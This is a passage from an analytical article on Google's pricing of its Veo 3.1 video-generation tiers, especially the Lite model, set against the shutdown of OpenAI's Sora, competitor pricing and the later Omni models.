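Sora also seems to have been a poor business. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, and quotes an executive who called this "completely unsustainable". Axios reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026) adds that industry sources thought Sora was behind competing models. Closing Sora ended a deal in which Disney would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

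### Did Google set prices by what customers will pay?

A company can sell several versions of a product so that customers with larger budgets pay more and those with smaller budgets still buy something. This works only if the cheaper version lacks something that the customers with larger budgets need. Lite fits that description because it can't produce 4K or, in the Gemini API, extend clips, and on Agent Platform it lacks security controls that a bank may require.

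In April, Google cut Veo 3.1 Fast's price by the largest percentage at 720p and left standard Veo 3.1's price unchanged, so standard went from 2.7 times Fast's 720p price to four times. Standard's customers were already paying 40 cents a second, and a cut for them might have done little except reduce Google's income. Fast's customers had just gained a reason to switch to Lite, which cost a third as much at 720p. The cut halved what they could save by switching.

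Google prices its text models in a similar way. On April 1, the day after it released Lite, Google introduced Flex and Priority, which let developers pay less for slower responses or more for faster ones. In August, a million output tokens from the text model Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $4.50 on Flex, $9.00 at the normal rate and $16.20 on Priority, according to ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini* (2026). Priority therefore cost 3.6 times as much as Flex.

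Some details don't fit a strategy of separating customers by what they will pay. Google cut Fast's 4K rate by as many cents as its 720p rate, although Lite can't make 4K and so gave 4K customers no reason to switch. Google also offers no discount to Veo customers who can wait, which would be an easy way to separate them from those who can't. Fast and standard have the same listed features, and viewers barely preferred standard in blind votes, so a buyer who tests both may stop paying for standard. The fourfold price difference between those two tiers may also partly reflect cost, if standard needs far more computing power.

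Sales figures for each tier would help settle this. After the cut, Fast customers had to buy 50% more 720p video to keep Google's revenue from them the same. If each second cost Google five cents to make (an invented figure), they had to buy twice as much to keep its profit the same. Google hasn't said how much more they bought or how many moved to Lite.

### Was Lite meant for Sora's developers?

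The timing of the price cut and the posts about video staying suggest that Google was trying to attract developers who used the Sora API. They needed a new supplier by September, and Google was offering them a lower price and a public commitment to video.

Google had almost certainly planned Lite before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, because the week between that announcement and Lite's release is very little time to train, test and release a model. Google was also already competing with Sora for OpenAI's customers. On March 19, five days before the announcement, it helped developers switch by making standard Veo 3.1 accept requests written in OpenAI's video format.

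Google may still have brought the release forward, or added the Fast price cut at the last minute. It hasn't said when it made either decision, or how many Sora developers it gained. Those who switched to Lite in the Gemini API may have had to move again soon. If Google shut Lite down on October 22 as scheduled, a developer who waited until the Sora API's last day to switch had four weeks on Lite.

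### Was Google answering Chinese competitors?

The Decoder wrote that with Sora gone, Google's serious competition came mainly from China, especially from Seedance 2.0, which it described as higher in quality but with copyright concerns. This is weak evidence that Google was responding to cheap Chinese models, because a lower price is an odd response to a better product. Veo's standard tier had the most to lose to a higher-quality model, and Google didn't change that tier's price.

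Evidence of price competition is clearer later in the year. A banner on Atlas Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing* advertised H3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, at 60% off and "from $0.02 per second". If two cents was the discounted price, the full price was five cents, the same as Lite's lowest rate. But the page covers a version of Omni that Google released in August, so the offer can't explain what Google did in March. Such competition more plausibly explains November's 30% cut to Omni, though Google hasn't said which competitors it considered in either case.

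### Did video become cheaper to generate?

Lite probably costs Google less to run than Fast. In Lite's model card, Google listed Flow and Google Workspace among the products that offered it. People mostly use those products through subscriptions, so Google bears the cost of each extra clip. Google would have less reason to offer Lite in them if doing so didn't save money.

Generating more pixels generally takes more computing power, so prices based on cost should rise with resolution. The next table compares each resolution's pixel count and price with those of 720p.

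| Resolution | Pixels | Lite | Fast, before the cut | Fast, now | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1080p | 2.25 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4K | 9 | – | 2.3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Lite's prices follow pixel count more closely than the other tiers' prices do, and the April cut moved Fast in the same direction. One possible explanation is that Google's margin on the cheap tiers is small, so it has to charge more for requests that cost more to serve, while its margin on the standard tier is large enough to absorb the extra cost. The comparison is rough because cost doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to pixel count, particularly if Google upscales video to produce the larger sizes.

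Cost can't explain all of the prices, though. Google released the Omni preview in June at ten cents a second. *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* called this "priced competitively" and "the same as Veo 3.1 Fast". In November, Google released Genie 4, which generates interactive worlds that a user can steer in real time, also at about ten cents a second, according to Releasebot. Three such different models are unlikely to cost the same to run. Ten cents looks more like a price Google thinks developers will accept.

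Computing power was also scarce at Google. In September, it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, partly to "maintain sufficient capacity". A company short of computing power has good reason to move customers from Fast to a lighter model, but less reason to cut Fast's price a week later.

The evidence that Google's costs were falling is stronger for November than for April. When Google cut Omni's price by 30% in November, it also doubled the rate limits for paying customers. A supplier short of capacity would be unlikely to do both unless each clip needed less computing or it had more hardware. Google gave no comparable sign in April. It hasn't published how much computing power a second of Veo video takes, and Lite's model card only refers readers to the older Veo 3 card for hardware information.

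### Google's other Lite models

Google had used the name "Lite" for cheap, high-volume models before. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Google) announced what was then the cheapest Gemini 2.5 text model, meant for customers with many requests, and a 40% cut in the price of audio input from the preview. Google's Nano Banana image models have had three tiers since June: Lite for speed and volume, Nano Banana 2 for general use, and Pro for complex professional work. Gupta described the three Veo tiers in almost the same way.

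| Model | Price | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.40 output | Still available to existing users on December 1, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 input, $1.50 output (August 2026) | Generally available since May 7, 2026 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | $0.034 per image | Generally available from its first day, June 30, 2026 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | From $0.05 per second | Preview on Agent Platform, probably shut down in the Gemini API |

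Google told developers more about quality when it released Nano Banana 2 Lite than when it released Veo 3.1 Lite. For the image model, it published a chart comparing ratings, speed and cost with those of competitors, and said each image takes four seconds to generate. Google provided neither a chart nor a generation time when it launched Veo 3.1 Lite. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nano Banana 2 Lite ranked fifth on a public ranking of image models.

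Gemini pricing also shows that a Lite tier doesn't have to stay cheap. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs two and a half times as much as 2.5 Flash-Lite for input and almost four times as much for output. The middle tier became more expensive too. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost three times as much as its predecessor. Google presumably thought the newer models were good enough that customers would pay more, and it could raise video prices for the same reason.

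Google sometimes replaces an older, larger model with a newer Lite one. Since December 1, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It also recommended replacing the original Nano Banana with Nano Banana 2 Lite. In both cases, Google treated the Lite model as good enough for the older model's customers. Veo 3.1 Lite is similar, since it roughly matched Fast in viewers' votes.

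### A better model or a cheaper one?

One criticism of the release is that developers needed a better model more than a cheaper one. Competitors already made better-looking video, and a lower price doesn't help a developer who needs a shot the model can't produce. Google also left the standard tier's price and quality unchanged, so the release offered nothing new to customers who cared most about quality.

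Many developers, however, have a limited budget. An app that can spend $5 a month on video for each subscriber could afford four eight-second clips on Fast at the March price for 720p, or twelve on Lite. For some apps, the extra clips are enough to turn a demonstration into a feature that people use every week.

For these developers, a lower price can also save more than better quality would. Lite cost a third as much as Fast at launch, so it cut the cost per usable clip by two thirds if the same share of its clips was usable. If half of a developer's Fast clips were usable, a perfect model at Fast's price would only have halved the cost per usable clip. Better quality saves more only when fewer than a third of the clips are usable, or when reviewing the failures takes a lot of paid time.

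So the criticism is fair for studios and advertisers with difficult shots, but much weaker for apps that make simple clips in bulk. Google answered it three months later, when it released Omni to developers at the end of June. Omni then ranked first for video generation on Video Arena, where users vote on competing clips, according to the DeepLearning.AI article on its release. It cost the same as Fast. In hindsight, a studio unhappy with Veo in March did better to wait than to switch tiers.

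### A lasting tier or a stopgap?

As a model, Lite looks like a stopgap. Google moved standard and Fast from preview to general availability on Agent Platform in 33 days, but has left Lite in preview for eight months. If the October shutdown went ahead, Lite was available in the Gemini API for less than seven months, about as long as the Sora app. The video platform Artlist (2026) describes Omni as "meant to be the replacement for Veo", although Google hasn't said this about its developer products as a whole.

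Google may have cut Fast's price to ten cents in April to prepare for Omni, which arrived 12 weeks later at the same price. Without the cut, Google's newest video model would have launched a third cheaper than its older middle tier. Google hasn't confirmed any such plan, and it may simply have matched Omni to Fast's existing price.

A cheap tier of some kind is more likely to last. Apps that make clips in bulk will still need one, and Google has kept a Lite version in several generations of its text models. Omni's 360p setting already meets part of that need, and Nangia described version 1.2 as "cost-effective", the word Google had used for Lite. Google could meet the rest with a Lite version of Omni or another price cut, but it has announced neither.

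A business that relies on Lite is at greater risk from having to switch models than from a price increase on Lite. Google has so far only lowered its Veo rates, but switching from Lite to Omni 1.2 raises the price of a second of 720p video by 39%. A product that is profitable at five cents a second but not at seven therefore depends on Google keeping Lite available.
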